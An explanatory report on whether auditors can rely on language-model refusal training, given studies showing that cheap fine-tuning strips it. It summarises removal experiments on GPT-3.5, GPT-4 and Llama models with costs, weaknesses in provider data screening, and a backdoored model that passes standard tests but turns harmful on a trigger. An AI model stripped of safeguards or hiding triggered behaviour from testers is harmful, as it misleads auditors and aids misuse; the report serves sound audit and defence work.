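# How far auditors can rely on safety training that can be removed

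## What is safety training, and when does an auditor rely on it?

Safety training is the part of a language model's development in which the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as the developer intends. For example, a chatbot may decline to help someone make a poison because of this training. An auditor independently examines an organisation and gives an opinion on whether it meets some standard, and a developer under audit may point to such refusals as one of its safeguards. The auditor can do less direct testing if the refusals are dependable, but if someone can remove them, the copy people use may lack the safeguard the auditor relied on.

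Researchers have shown since 2023 that further training on a few examples can undo a model's refusals. How much this matters for an audit depends on who can do the further training and how much testing the auditor planned to skip by relying on safety training.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units joined in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights to improve the model's output. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model, so anyone with a copy of them can run it and can change how it behaves by changing the weights.

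The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not reliably answer questions helpfully or refuse the ones it should. Given a dangerous question, it tends to continue the text in whatever way its training data makes likely.

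Post-training follows, and takes much less computing power. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on a comparatively small set of chosen examples. For safety purposes these pair harmful requests with refusals, and the developer mixes in harmless requests with useful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Reinforcement learning then works on answers that the model itself produces. The procedure rewards some and penalises others, and the weights shift towards whatever earns the reward. Human raters may supply the judgments, or another AI model may do so by comparing answers with a written set of principles, often called a constitution. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose constitution prohibits answers that might help someone cause large-scale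 harm. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.)

Models may refuse some requests even if nobody trained them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which claims that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety-specific training data. That is convenient for the developer, but an auditor who relied on these refusals would be crediting a safeguard that nobody designed.

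Whatever its origin, the refusal is a tendency in the same weights that carry the model's knowledge of chemistry or code, not the result of looking up a separate list of forbidden topics. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the pretraining data. Refusal training instead teaches the model to withhold an answer that it may well be able to give.

### Who can change the weights

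How a developer releases a model determines who can alter this behaviour. The weights of a closed model stay on the provider's machines, and users can only send inputs and see outputs through a website or programming interface. This restriction holds only while nobody steals the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists protecting the weights as a separate defence because an attacker who has them may be able to bypass many of the other measures against misuse.

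Some providers also offer hosted fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads examples and the provider runs the extra training and keeps the resulting weights. An insurer might use this to make a model write in its house style. The customer never sees the weights but changes them through its choice of examples. The provider can still inspect the examples, refuse the job, test the customised model before anyone uses it, and filter its inputs and outputs afterwards.

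An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone may download, run and change. In practice, the developer cannot recall the weights and has no general way to see what people do with their copies. The same weights can also be distributed through several channels at once, so an opinion about "the model" is incomplete until the auditor establishes which copies it covers.

### The controls around the model

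In auditing, a control is a measure for preventing a failure, or for detecting and correcting it. Safety training is a control that works by shaping the model's behaviour. Procedural controls govern what people do, such as who approves a release, who reviews the test results and who may access the weights. A third group of controls operates outside the model, on the traffic and the accounts. Filters belong to the system rather than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

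Clymer and colleagues give their imaginary developer a full set of safeguards. Besides refusal training, it has an input classifier that rejects and logs harmful requests, and an output classifier that reads the request and answer together and can block the answer. The developer suspends and then bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and it checks identities to make it hard for banned users to return under another name. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Under its procedural policies, the developer does not deploy an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds a set threshold. It keeps testing after release, and must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate crosses the threshold.

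These controls do different jobs, so an auditor should not count them as if they were the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, and reduces risk only if an alert leads in time to human review, restricted access or a rollback. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts training in the first layer of safeguards, classifiers at deployment in the second, and tools that help trace misuse, such as watermarks, in the third. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. The imaginary developer trains both the assistant and the classifiers on the same discovered jailbreaks, so an unreported attack might get past both.

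How a model is released also determines which layers of protection it has. If hosted fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the provider's filters still run, but someone who downloads an open-weight model decides whether to use filters.

### Audit risk

The usual way of reasoning about reliance comes from the audit of company accounts. In the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditors of listed companies. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material error or fraud, and breaks it into components that auditors commonly write as a product:

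audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

With some adjustment, the same terms apply to a model that might assist serious harm. Inherent risk is the chance that the model would give someone real help towards such harm without any controls. It rises with the model's capabilities and the number of people who have access to it. Clymer and colleagues come close to measuring it directly by assessing a "pre-mitigation" assistant, a version trained to answer every request. Control risk is the chance that the developer's controls fail to prevent that help, or to catch and correct the failure in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss the failure. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a favourable opinion on a model whose safeguards do not work.

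An auditor relies on controls by setting control risk below its maximum. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor must first obtain evidence by testing those controls. An auditor who does not rely on controls sets control risk at the maximum and makes up for it with direct testing.

Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent and takes inherent risk to be 100 percent. If control risk is also 100 percent, the auditor's own tests may have at most a 5 percent chance of missing a failure. That limit rises to 10 percent if the auditor judges that the controls would stop half of all failures, and to 50 percent if control risk is 10 percent. Now suppose the auditor sets control risk at 10 percent because the model's refusals looked excellent, and does only enough testing to meet the 50 percent limit. If somebody then removes the refusals and no other control is in place, control risk is actually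 100 percent. The tests still have a 50 percent chance of missing a failure, so the audit risk is 50 percent, ten times what the auditor intended.

Such figures are not measurements. The multiplication appears in an appendix to *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling. The appendix splits detection risk into two factors and warns that the formula leaves out things that influence each component. It also treats the risks as independent. That assumption is less plausible for misuse, because a person who wants harmful help looks for requests that both the developer and the auditor overlooked.

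Sampling has the same problem. In the PCAOB standard's example, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude, with acceptably low risk, that the true deviation rate is no more than 5 percent. An auditor who sees a model refuse 60 out of 60 harmful requests can draw the same conclusion only if those requests represent the population, which here includes requests that a determined user has reworded many times. A 5 percent failure rate is also far worse when the user can try again. If the attempts were independent, 14 of them would have a better than even chance of producing at least one success.

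### The European rules for very large platforms

This approach already applies to digital services in the European Union. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte carry out these audits (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, *Doing Audits Right?*, 2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the method and defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor "issues an incorrect audit opinion or reaches an incorrect conclusion" about the provider's compliance, "considering detection risks, inherent risks and control risks". Auditors must analyse these three risks for every obligation before they begin their procedures, though the regulation doesn't require them to multiply the risks together. They must then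 do enough work to reach a reasonable level of assurance, which the regulation describes as high but not absolute.

The European Commission's audit rules mention language models by name. When a platform deploys chat functions or recommender systems built on these models, the Commission wants the auditor to assess the provider's controls first and consider how robust they are when choosing tests. If the controls are weak or incomplete, the auditor should combine methods, which for algorithmic systems can include adversarial testing. The rules cover a model only when a designated platform or search engine deploys it, so they are a precedent for auditing model developers but don't establish a system for doing so.

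In the regulation, inherent risk concerns non-compliance, but control risk and detection risk concern a "misstatement", meaning an omission, misrepresentation or error in what the provider tells the auditor. Harmful assistance by a model is a different kind of failure, so an auditor who borrows the formula has to replace "misstatement" with "harmful assistance" throughout. The European Commission's definition also covers misstatements in the testing environment that the provider makes available, and this part applies without change. A provider could create such a misstatement, intentionally or not, by letting the auditor test the standard model while customers use fine-tuned versions of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes third-party audits of the leading developers, grades audits by AI Assurance Levels, and only the higher levels aim to address deliberate deception by the company.

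### Good design and continued operation

Auditors who want to rely on a control assess both its design and its operation. PCAOB's *AS 2201* calls the first design effectiveness, meaning that the control would achieve its objective if competent people operated it as prescribed, and the second operating effectiveness, meaning that it is working as designed. A rule that two managers must sign every large payment may be well designed and still fail for months because one of them signs blank forms. The EU regulation similarly has auditors assess whether measures against risk were "appropriately designed and executed".

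The design question for safety training is whether the trained model, unmodified, refuses enough of what it should. To answer it, the auditor needs to know what the training was for and how the developer tested it. Published frameworks sometimes say little about this. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that xAI's framework mentioned safety training without further detail.

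The operating question is harder to apply to a model, because no employee performs a refusal. The question becomes whether the weights in use are the ones the auditor tested. Even an honest developer may change them often. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that updates its assistant and classifiers every 24 hours to close newly found holes. This is good practice, but it means that last month's test results describe a model no longer in use. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) observes that logging, access control and monitoring change more slowly than models do, so evidence about them may stay valid for longer. The PCAOB standard gives more weight to tests that cover a longer period. For a model, this would mean repeating the refusal tests on successive versions, including the customised ones.

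Safety training can also fail in operation without obvious signs. An altered model may still answer ordinary questions fluently, with no equivalent of a missing signature for anyone to find.

### Removal and bypass

A model's refusals can fail in two ways that look identical on the screen. In a lasting removal, someone has changed the weights, and that copy of the model lacks the safeguard in every later conversation. In a bypass, or jailbreak, only the input changes, so the next user who asks plainly still gets a refusal. Some jailbreaks do spread. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as an automatic or trivially easy way to turn any question into an input that gets the answer unrestricted access would give. While such a jailbreak works, its practical effect can come close to removal, but the provider of a closed model can still block it for everyone.

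Assessing the risk of bypass therefore requires testing the whole deployed system under attack and measuring how much effort attacks take as well as how often they succeed. In the safety case, testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer plots the number of requests they fulfil against the hours they spend. The auditor can then examine how quickly the provider detects and fixes new jailbreaks, since a control that corrects failures in time still lowers control risk.

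All of this depends on the safeguards staying in place and working throughout the deployment, a condition the same safety case states explicitly. Clymer and colleagues can assume this because they write about assistants that a developer serves through its own interface. Removing the safety training breaks the condition, and more jailbreak testing on the original model will not reveal the removal. The auditor has to find out who can change the weights, by permission or by theft, and whether the provider would know. For hosted fine-tuning, that means examining how the provider screens training examples and testing customised versions directly. For open weights, it means testing the model after deliberate attempts to strip its refusals, because the provider cannot restore them in other people's copies.

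In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system does, from process-oriented audits, which examine how its provider is run, and argues that a workable audit needs elements of both. Jailbreak tests are technology-oriented, so a provider can pass all of them even if it lets any of its engineers replace the weights.

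## How little further training does it take to undo safety training?

In one of the earliest experiments, ten training examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. Four research teams reported results of this kind in October and November 2023, working with models that OpenAI, Meta and other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. The teams used ordinary fine-tuning, which an insurer might use to teach a model its house style, and only the content of their examples was unusual.

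The question had become practical that summer, when OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of its closed models, and Meta's guide to its open-weight Llama 2 models recommended fine-tuning for custom products. Until then, safety work had mostly dealt with people who could prompt a model but not change it.

### What ten examples did to GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after customisation. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where they had no more control than any paying customer. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights.

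The experiments used three kinds of training data. The first was 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. The second was ten examples that the researchers wrote to weaken the model's refusals, though none was openly harmful. The third was harmless data from public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers, the sort developers use to make models more useful.

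To measure the effect, the team collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, such as malware and fraud. None of these requests appeared in the harmful training data. GPT-4, a more capable OpenAI model, used the policy to score each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The team reported the average score and the "harmfulness rate", the share of requests whose answers scored 5.

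GPT-3.5 Turbo began with a harmfulness rate of 1.8 percent on the 330 requests. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the rate to 88.8 percent, and using 100 examples raised it to 91.8 percent. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose somewhat less, from 0.3 percent to 50 percent with ten examples and to about 80 percent with either 50 or 100.

Both models seem to have learned a general readiness to comply, which they then applied to requests they had not been trained on. Ten examples could not have taught either model the answers to hundreds of different requests. Qi and colleagues point out that developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, while a hundred or fewer largely undid it.

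The ten examples with no openly harmful content did almost as much damage. They took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0 to 87.3 percent and Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0 to as much as 72.1 percent. The harmless collections had a smaller effect, but one that a customer could cause without meaning to: after fine-tuning on one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate went from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. (The starting rates differ because the team gave the models different standing instructions in each experiment.)

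An auditor who tested the standard GPT-3.5 Turbo on these 330 requests could reasonably have called its refusals effective. But a customer's copy fine-tuned on ten examples, also running on OpenAI's machines, would have given the most harmful grade of answer to nearly nine in ten of the same requests.

### Other developers and larger models

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested eight open-weight models from five organisations, which had used different training data and methods. This made it less likely that safety training had been easy to undo only because Meta and OpenAI had done it badly. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples, which they estimated would take one hour on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which developers train and run models. They then asked 200 harmful questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, and kept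 all three subjects out of the training examples to make the test harder.

Before the training, the eight models gave answers that broke the rules on 0 to 25.5 percent of the questions. Afterwards, they did so on 98 to 99.5 percent. Yang and colleagues also varied the number of harmful examples for one model, Llama-2-13B-Chat, whose safety training had used about 100,000 examples. Training on 50 harmful examples led it to break the rules on 93 percent of the questions, 100 examples on 99.5 percent, and 500 on all of them. The training examples were in English, but the two models that the team tested in Chinese and French also broke the rules on at least 88 percent of the questions in those languages.

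These models were fairly small, with 7 or 13 billion weights. A larger model might have been harder to alter, or at least too expensive for most people to train. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights and was the most capable open-weight model at its release. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that saves memory by training only a small set of added weights. This let them use a single GPU and spend less than $200, including the cost of producing the examples.

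The original model refused 744 of Lermen and colleagues' 783 harmful test requests, or 95 percent, while the altered one refused 5. The researchers also compared removing safety training with bypassing it, using a second, published set of 520 requests. The unaltered Llama 2 models still refused between 35 and 55 percent of these when attacked with a simple jailbreak. The altered 70-billion-weight model refused about 1 percent without the jailbreak and none with it. Removal therefore reduced refusals much more than this jailbreak did, but better jailbreaks exist, so the comparison doesn't establish that removal always does more than bypass. The researchers kept the altered weights and the training data private, and urged developers to evaluate the risk from fine-tuning before they release weights.

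The last of the four studies, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023), examined GPT-4, then the most capable model available. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training in which human judgments supply the reward.) The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples through OpenAI's service and tested it on 59 held-back requests. One researcher graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of the 59 requests, most of them borderline cases such as an advertisement for payday loans. The fine-tuned version did so for 56.

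Zhan and colleagues then wrote 16 more demanding requests, on subjects further from the training examples. The fine-tuned model answered ten immediately and refused six. It answered those six after further conversation, though the same kind of conversation did not get the original GPT-4 to answer. The team estimated that repeating the whole process would cost less than $245, including about $63 for training. The largest cost was the labour of writing harmful requests.

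| Study | Model | Examples | Cost | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Answers with the top harm score: 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | Not stated | Answers with the top harm score: 0.3% to 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models, 7 to 13 billion weights | 100 | One GPU-hour | Answers that broke the rules: 0–25.5% to 98–99.5% |
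| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Not stated | Under $200 | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 (estimate) | Harmful answers: 6.8% to 94.9% |

The rows don't support a ranking of the models, because each team asked different questions and counted something different. The costs aren't directly comparable either, since the $0.20 is the charge for a training job, while the two larger sums include making the examples. The table also doesn't give the smallest number of examples that would have worked, and GPT-4 may have needed far fewer than 340.

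### How much the figures can bear

Some of the test sets are small. If the 59 requests put to GPT-4 were a random sample, the true rate of harmful answers could plausibly be from about 86 to 99 percent for the fine-tuned model and from about 2 to 16 percent for the original. Those ranges are too far apart for chance to explain the change. However, the requests were not a random sample. The researchers wrote them from usage policies or took them from published lists, and no one knows how closely they resemble what a person with a harmful purpose would ask.

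Results also vary from one run to the next. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. They scored the results on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one version of a model complied with 73 percent of the requests and another with 82 percent. Scores for a single unchanged model also varied when its answers were randomly sampled. Even so, the fine-tuned models were well above the originals in harmfulness every time. Variation of this size could not explain a rise from 2 to 89 percent, but it could explain the gap between the 88.8 percent that Qi and colleagues found with ten examples and the 91.8 percent with a hundred.

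Most large tests use another language model as the grader, because people are slow and expensive. The grader that Fraser and colleagues used had agreed with human graders with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good, but it leaves a fair number of disputed answers. These would matter to an auditor who had to decide whether a customised model fails 4 percent of the time or 6, though they hardly matter when a model stops refusing altogether.

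Scores before fine-tuning can differ even more than this between studies. In the main experiment by Qi and colleagues, unaltered GPT-3.5 averaged 1.13 on the five-point harm scale. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) used the same scoring method with a different list of requests, and unaltered GPT-3.5 averaged 4.33. An auditor therefore has to compare the original and altered models on the same test under the same conditions, rather than take the baseline from another study.

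Counting refusals can misjudge how much harmful help a model gives. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. For their own set of requests, they also had a person read the altered model's answers, and they used whichever count was higher. Phrase searches alone can miss harmful answers. Yang and colleagues noticed that some answers called the request illegal and then fulfilled it, so they checked the remaining answers by hand. Refusal counts can also overstate harm, because an answer that complies may be of no use to anyone. Fraser and colleagues describe two fine-tuned models that complied with the same request for hate speech, one with an essentially harmless text and the other with a highly toxic one.

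Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for how realistic or how large the resulting harm would be. In audit terms, these experiments provide strong evidence about control risk but little about inherent risk.

### Whether removal has become harder

Developers have known about these results since 2023 and have had several generations of models in which to respond, but the clearest trend in published work is that removing safety training takes less effort. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimated that it took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The paper reports that standard methods took 5 minutes and less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's successor to Llama 2, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight version. Comparing these costs with the $200 budget for Llama 2 exaggerates the fall, because that budget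 also covered making the training examples. But anyone who already has the examples can now repeat the training on either version of Llama 3 for less than $2.50.

One result suggests that safety training may be getting harder to undo. *Safe LoRA* (2024), a study of a method for protecting models during fine-tuning, reported that Llama 3 needed stronger training than Llama 2 before it stopped refusing. In the same tests, Llama 3 was somewhat less safe than Llama 2 to begin with. How reliably a model refuses and how hard its refusals are to remove thus appear to be separate properties, and an auditor who measures only the first may misjudge the second. Llama 3's extra resistance was small, however, given how quickly *Badllama 3* overcame it.

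More recent models have fared no better. Microsoft (2026) reported on its security blog in February that 15 open-weight models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen 3, lost their safeguards after training on a single prompt. Although the prompt was a fairly mild one about fake news, GPT-OSS became more compliant across every category of harm in a broad benchmark, which fits the earlier finding that models learn a general readiness to comply. The single prompt isn't comparable to the ten examples used on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because Microsoft's training went over it repeatedly. Microsoft also cautions that safety training still reduces harmful output in many real deployments, where nobody is trying to remove it.

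Other studies have found similar results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found an effective way to tamper with each of the 21 open-weight models in their main comparison. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that safety scores fell substantially across 16 models, including closed ones from Google and OpenAI.

The main gap in this evidence is model size. Microsoft's models had between 7 and 20 billion weights, and those in the main *TamperBench* comparison had at most 8 billion, whereas the largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. Larger models cost more to train, and some people lack the equipment to do it. But refusals showed no sign of being more durable in the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. If a developer claims that a newer or larger model resists fine-tuning,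 that model would be an exception to the published pattern, so an auditor can reasonably ask to see the test.

### Fine-tuning through the provider's service

A provider that offers hosted fine-tuning can protect a model's refusals by restricting who may fine-tune which models, screening the customer's training examples, adding its own safety examples, and testing the customised model before the customer uses it.

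OpenAI's fine-tuning service has had the most outside scrutiny. Researchers have kept using it since the first studies. Fraser and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini in 2025 and noted that OpenAI screened training data for openly harmful examples. Guo and colleagues' 16 models included versions of Gemini, which outsiders could fine-tune only through Google. However, the detailed tests of safeguards date from 2023, and OpenAI was changing its safeguards during the tests. The tests show how each kind of safeguard can fail, but an auditor would need newer evidence of what a provider does today.

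In 2023, OpenAI did not yet offer GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public, and Zhan and colleagues got access as part of a testing effort with the company. Restricting access this way reduces the number of people who could misuse the service and makes it easier to trace anyone who does. It can't prevent an approved customer from accidentally weakening a model's safety training.

OpenAI's early checks on training data let through all 100 of the openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. The team then ran the same examples through three general-purpose moderation tools, which flagged 4 to 17 percent of the requests and 17 to 27 percent of the answers. GPT-4 flagged every example when they gave it the usage policy and asked it to judge. Better screening was therefore technically possible in 2023, and OpenAI may have kept its filter lenient to avoid rejecting legitimate customers. Screening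 also requires the provider to inspect data that customers may consider confidential.

OpenAI tightened its filter after Zhan and colleagues disclosed their findings, but their examples still passed when they tried again. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* found that by December 2023 the filter blocked openly harmful training sets for GPT-4. Other sets passed, and fine-tuning on them raised the model's average harm score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. Both Hossain and colleagues and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, report that customers who try to evade data screening can do so. An auditor cannot tell from a low count of rejected training jobs alone whether customers are honest or the screen is missing harmful data.

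A provider can add safety examples to every training job, so this control doesn't depend on spotting a problem first. Qi and colleagues tested it by mixing harmful requests paired with refusals into the training data. With 100 harmful examples and no safety examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 91.8 percent. Adding ten safety examples reduced it to 72.1 percent, and adding 100 reduced it to 23 percent. That is a large improvement for a simple measure, but the rate is still more than ten times the original model's 1.8 percent. This control may justify some reduction in the auditor's direct testing of customised models, but a much smaller one than if their harmfulness rate were as low as the standard model's.

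The last of the four, testing the customised model itself, is the most direct because it measures the outcome. A provider could run a set of harmful requests against each new version and withhold any that fail. Qi and colleagues recommend this but also show its limit. They produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the trainer. It had a harmfulness rate of 4.2 percent on their usual 330 requests, close enough to the original's to pass most tests. The rate was 63.3 percent when the same requests carried the signal. Such tests can catch a customer who has weakened a model by accident or without trying to hide it. An auditor who wants to rule out deliberate concealment would also have to look at the training data and at how the model behaves in use.

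## Does fine-tuning for harmless purposes also weaken safety training?

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose often weakens its refusals, though the size of the effect varies widely and some models become safer. A clinic might train a model on medical questions, or a shop might train one on its past emails. Neither wants to weaken the model's refusals, and a provider that screens their training data for harmful content will find nothing to reject. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo became more harmful after training on everyday instructions. Researchers have since studied how often this happens, what causes it and how customers could avoid it.

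### How far safety falls

Fraser and colleagues worked with two models small enough to train on consumer hardware, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3. They trained each on two public collections of instructions with helpful answers, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each and leaving out any questions about safety. Each run made five passes over the data, and the team saved the model after every pass. They repeated each run with five random seeds. Together with a follow-up experiment, this gave them 150 versions to test.

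Fine-tuning made the model less safe in all four pairings of model and data. In the follow-up, the team kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on these did much less damage, and a single pass over the Dolly version even made the model safer. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from new content, and less from further training itself.

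GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, complied with fewer unsafe requests on average after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same collections through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's log recorded that the service checked each model against OpenAI's usage policies before releasing it, and the team suspects there are further safeguards during training or when the model answers. From outside OpenAI, they could not tell which safeguard caused the drop. However, the fine-tuned versions also produced some highly toxic answers of a kind that the original had not.

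The effect appears in medical models built for real use. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two such models with the general-purpose Qwen3 models their developer had built them from. The smaller medical model scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for its original, and the larger one's score fell even further. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medical models were less safe than the models they came from, but a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently safer.

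Results from general-purpose models are mixed too. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. They asked each version 1,840 safety questions and had another model judge the answers. After the mathematics training, the rate of harmful answers rose from 9.4 to 11.2 percent for Llama-3.2-1B but fell from 27.0 to 8.5 percent for Qwen-3-4B, which had started with much more room to improve.

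### Why harmless examples can do this

An early explanation was that a few examples in the fine-tuning data cause most of the weakening in safety training. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, selected 100 examples that looked harmless, and a model trained on them complied with more than 70 percent of harmful requests, compared with below 20 percent after training on randomly chosen examples. If this were the whole explanation, a provider could find the risky examples and remove them.

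In a later experiment, random examples were enough to weaken safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, on ordinary Alpaca or Dolly examples. (This is a different team from the one that tested 16 models with 1,000 harmless examples.) Guo, Chen and colleagues also tried the examples that two published methods rated least likely to hurt safety. Even after training on 100 of those, the Llama model gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests that Qi and colleagues had published. Removing the riskiest examples can reduce the damage but doesn't prevent it.

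The training method made a large difference. The table gives the results for the standard Llama 3.1 model, trained either by changing all its weights or with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training on Alpaca | Harmful answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
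| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

MMLU offers four answers to each question, so a score of 28 percent is close to guessing. No business would knowingly deploy that version, and many would reject the one that fell to 55 percent. The last row is more worrying for an auditor, because the model kept nearly all its knowledge and still gave harmful answers to 44.8 percent of the requests. The same LoRA training affected Qwen2.5 far less, raising its rate of harmful answers from 7.3 to 9.1 percent.

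Guo and colleagues also gave copies of the Llama model extra safety training, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until the copies answered none of the harmful requests. When the researchers then trained all the weights on 100 ordinary examples, the copy with 256 safety examples gave harmful answers to 85.7 percent of the requests, and the copy with about 10,000 did so for 59.6 percent. The copy with 256 ended up worse than the standard model.

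The team proposes that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognise a harmful request but disturbs the step that turns recognition into refusal, which they call "output routing". To locate the disturbance, they measured how strongly a small change in each part of the weights could affect a given answer. After training on 100 examples, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold for refusals in one component of the last layer, but only 1.2-fold for answers to a science quiz. They then traced the model's processing layer by layer and found that the refusal signal still rose, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher.

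In a further test, the researchers copied the last layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the start of an answer. This restored 96.9 percent of the original margin of refusal over compliance. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because the last layer's activity almost directly determines the next word, so copying it would probably restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage began.

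The repair experiments support the explanation better. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting each answer with a fixed apology cut the rate of harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the copy with the most safety training, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the other. An apology adds no knowledge of what is harmful, so the model must have kept much of that knowledge. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes, from a different analysis, that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour within the weights without erasing it.

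### The trade-off between safety and new skills

Customers who want to keep a model safe can add safety examples to their own training data or limit how far training moves the weights. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) worked out how much each method should reduce safety or skill. They measure safety and skill by loss, a number that falls as the model's answers get closer to the desired ones. A model's "gap" is the difference between its loss and the lowest achievable loss.

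With added safety examples, training minimises a weighted sum:

task loss + λ × safety loss

The number λ is the weight given to safety during fine-tuning. One part of the upper limit on the safety gap is proportional to 1/λ, so doubling λ halves it. The other parts depend on how closely the customer's safety examples resemble the developer's originals, so no value of λ can make up for a poor match. The developer may never have published those originals.

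The limit on the skill gap grows in proportion to λ and also depends on how much the safety answers and the task answers disagree on requests that occur in both datasets. A model trained to edit code should therefore lose little skill when safety examples about general conversation are added, because the two sets of requests hardly overlap. A general assistant will probably lose more.

For limited movement of the weights, the result is:

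safety gap after training ≤ safety gap before + L × ε

Here ε is the greatest distance that the weights may move, and L is how steeply the safety loss can change near the original model. A small ε offers little protection if L is large, so a customer's promise to change the weights only slightly gives little assurance until someone has measured L.

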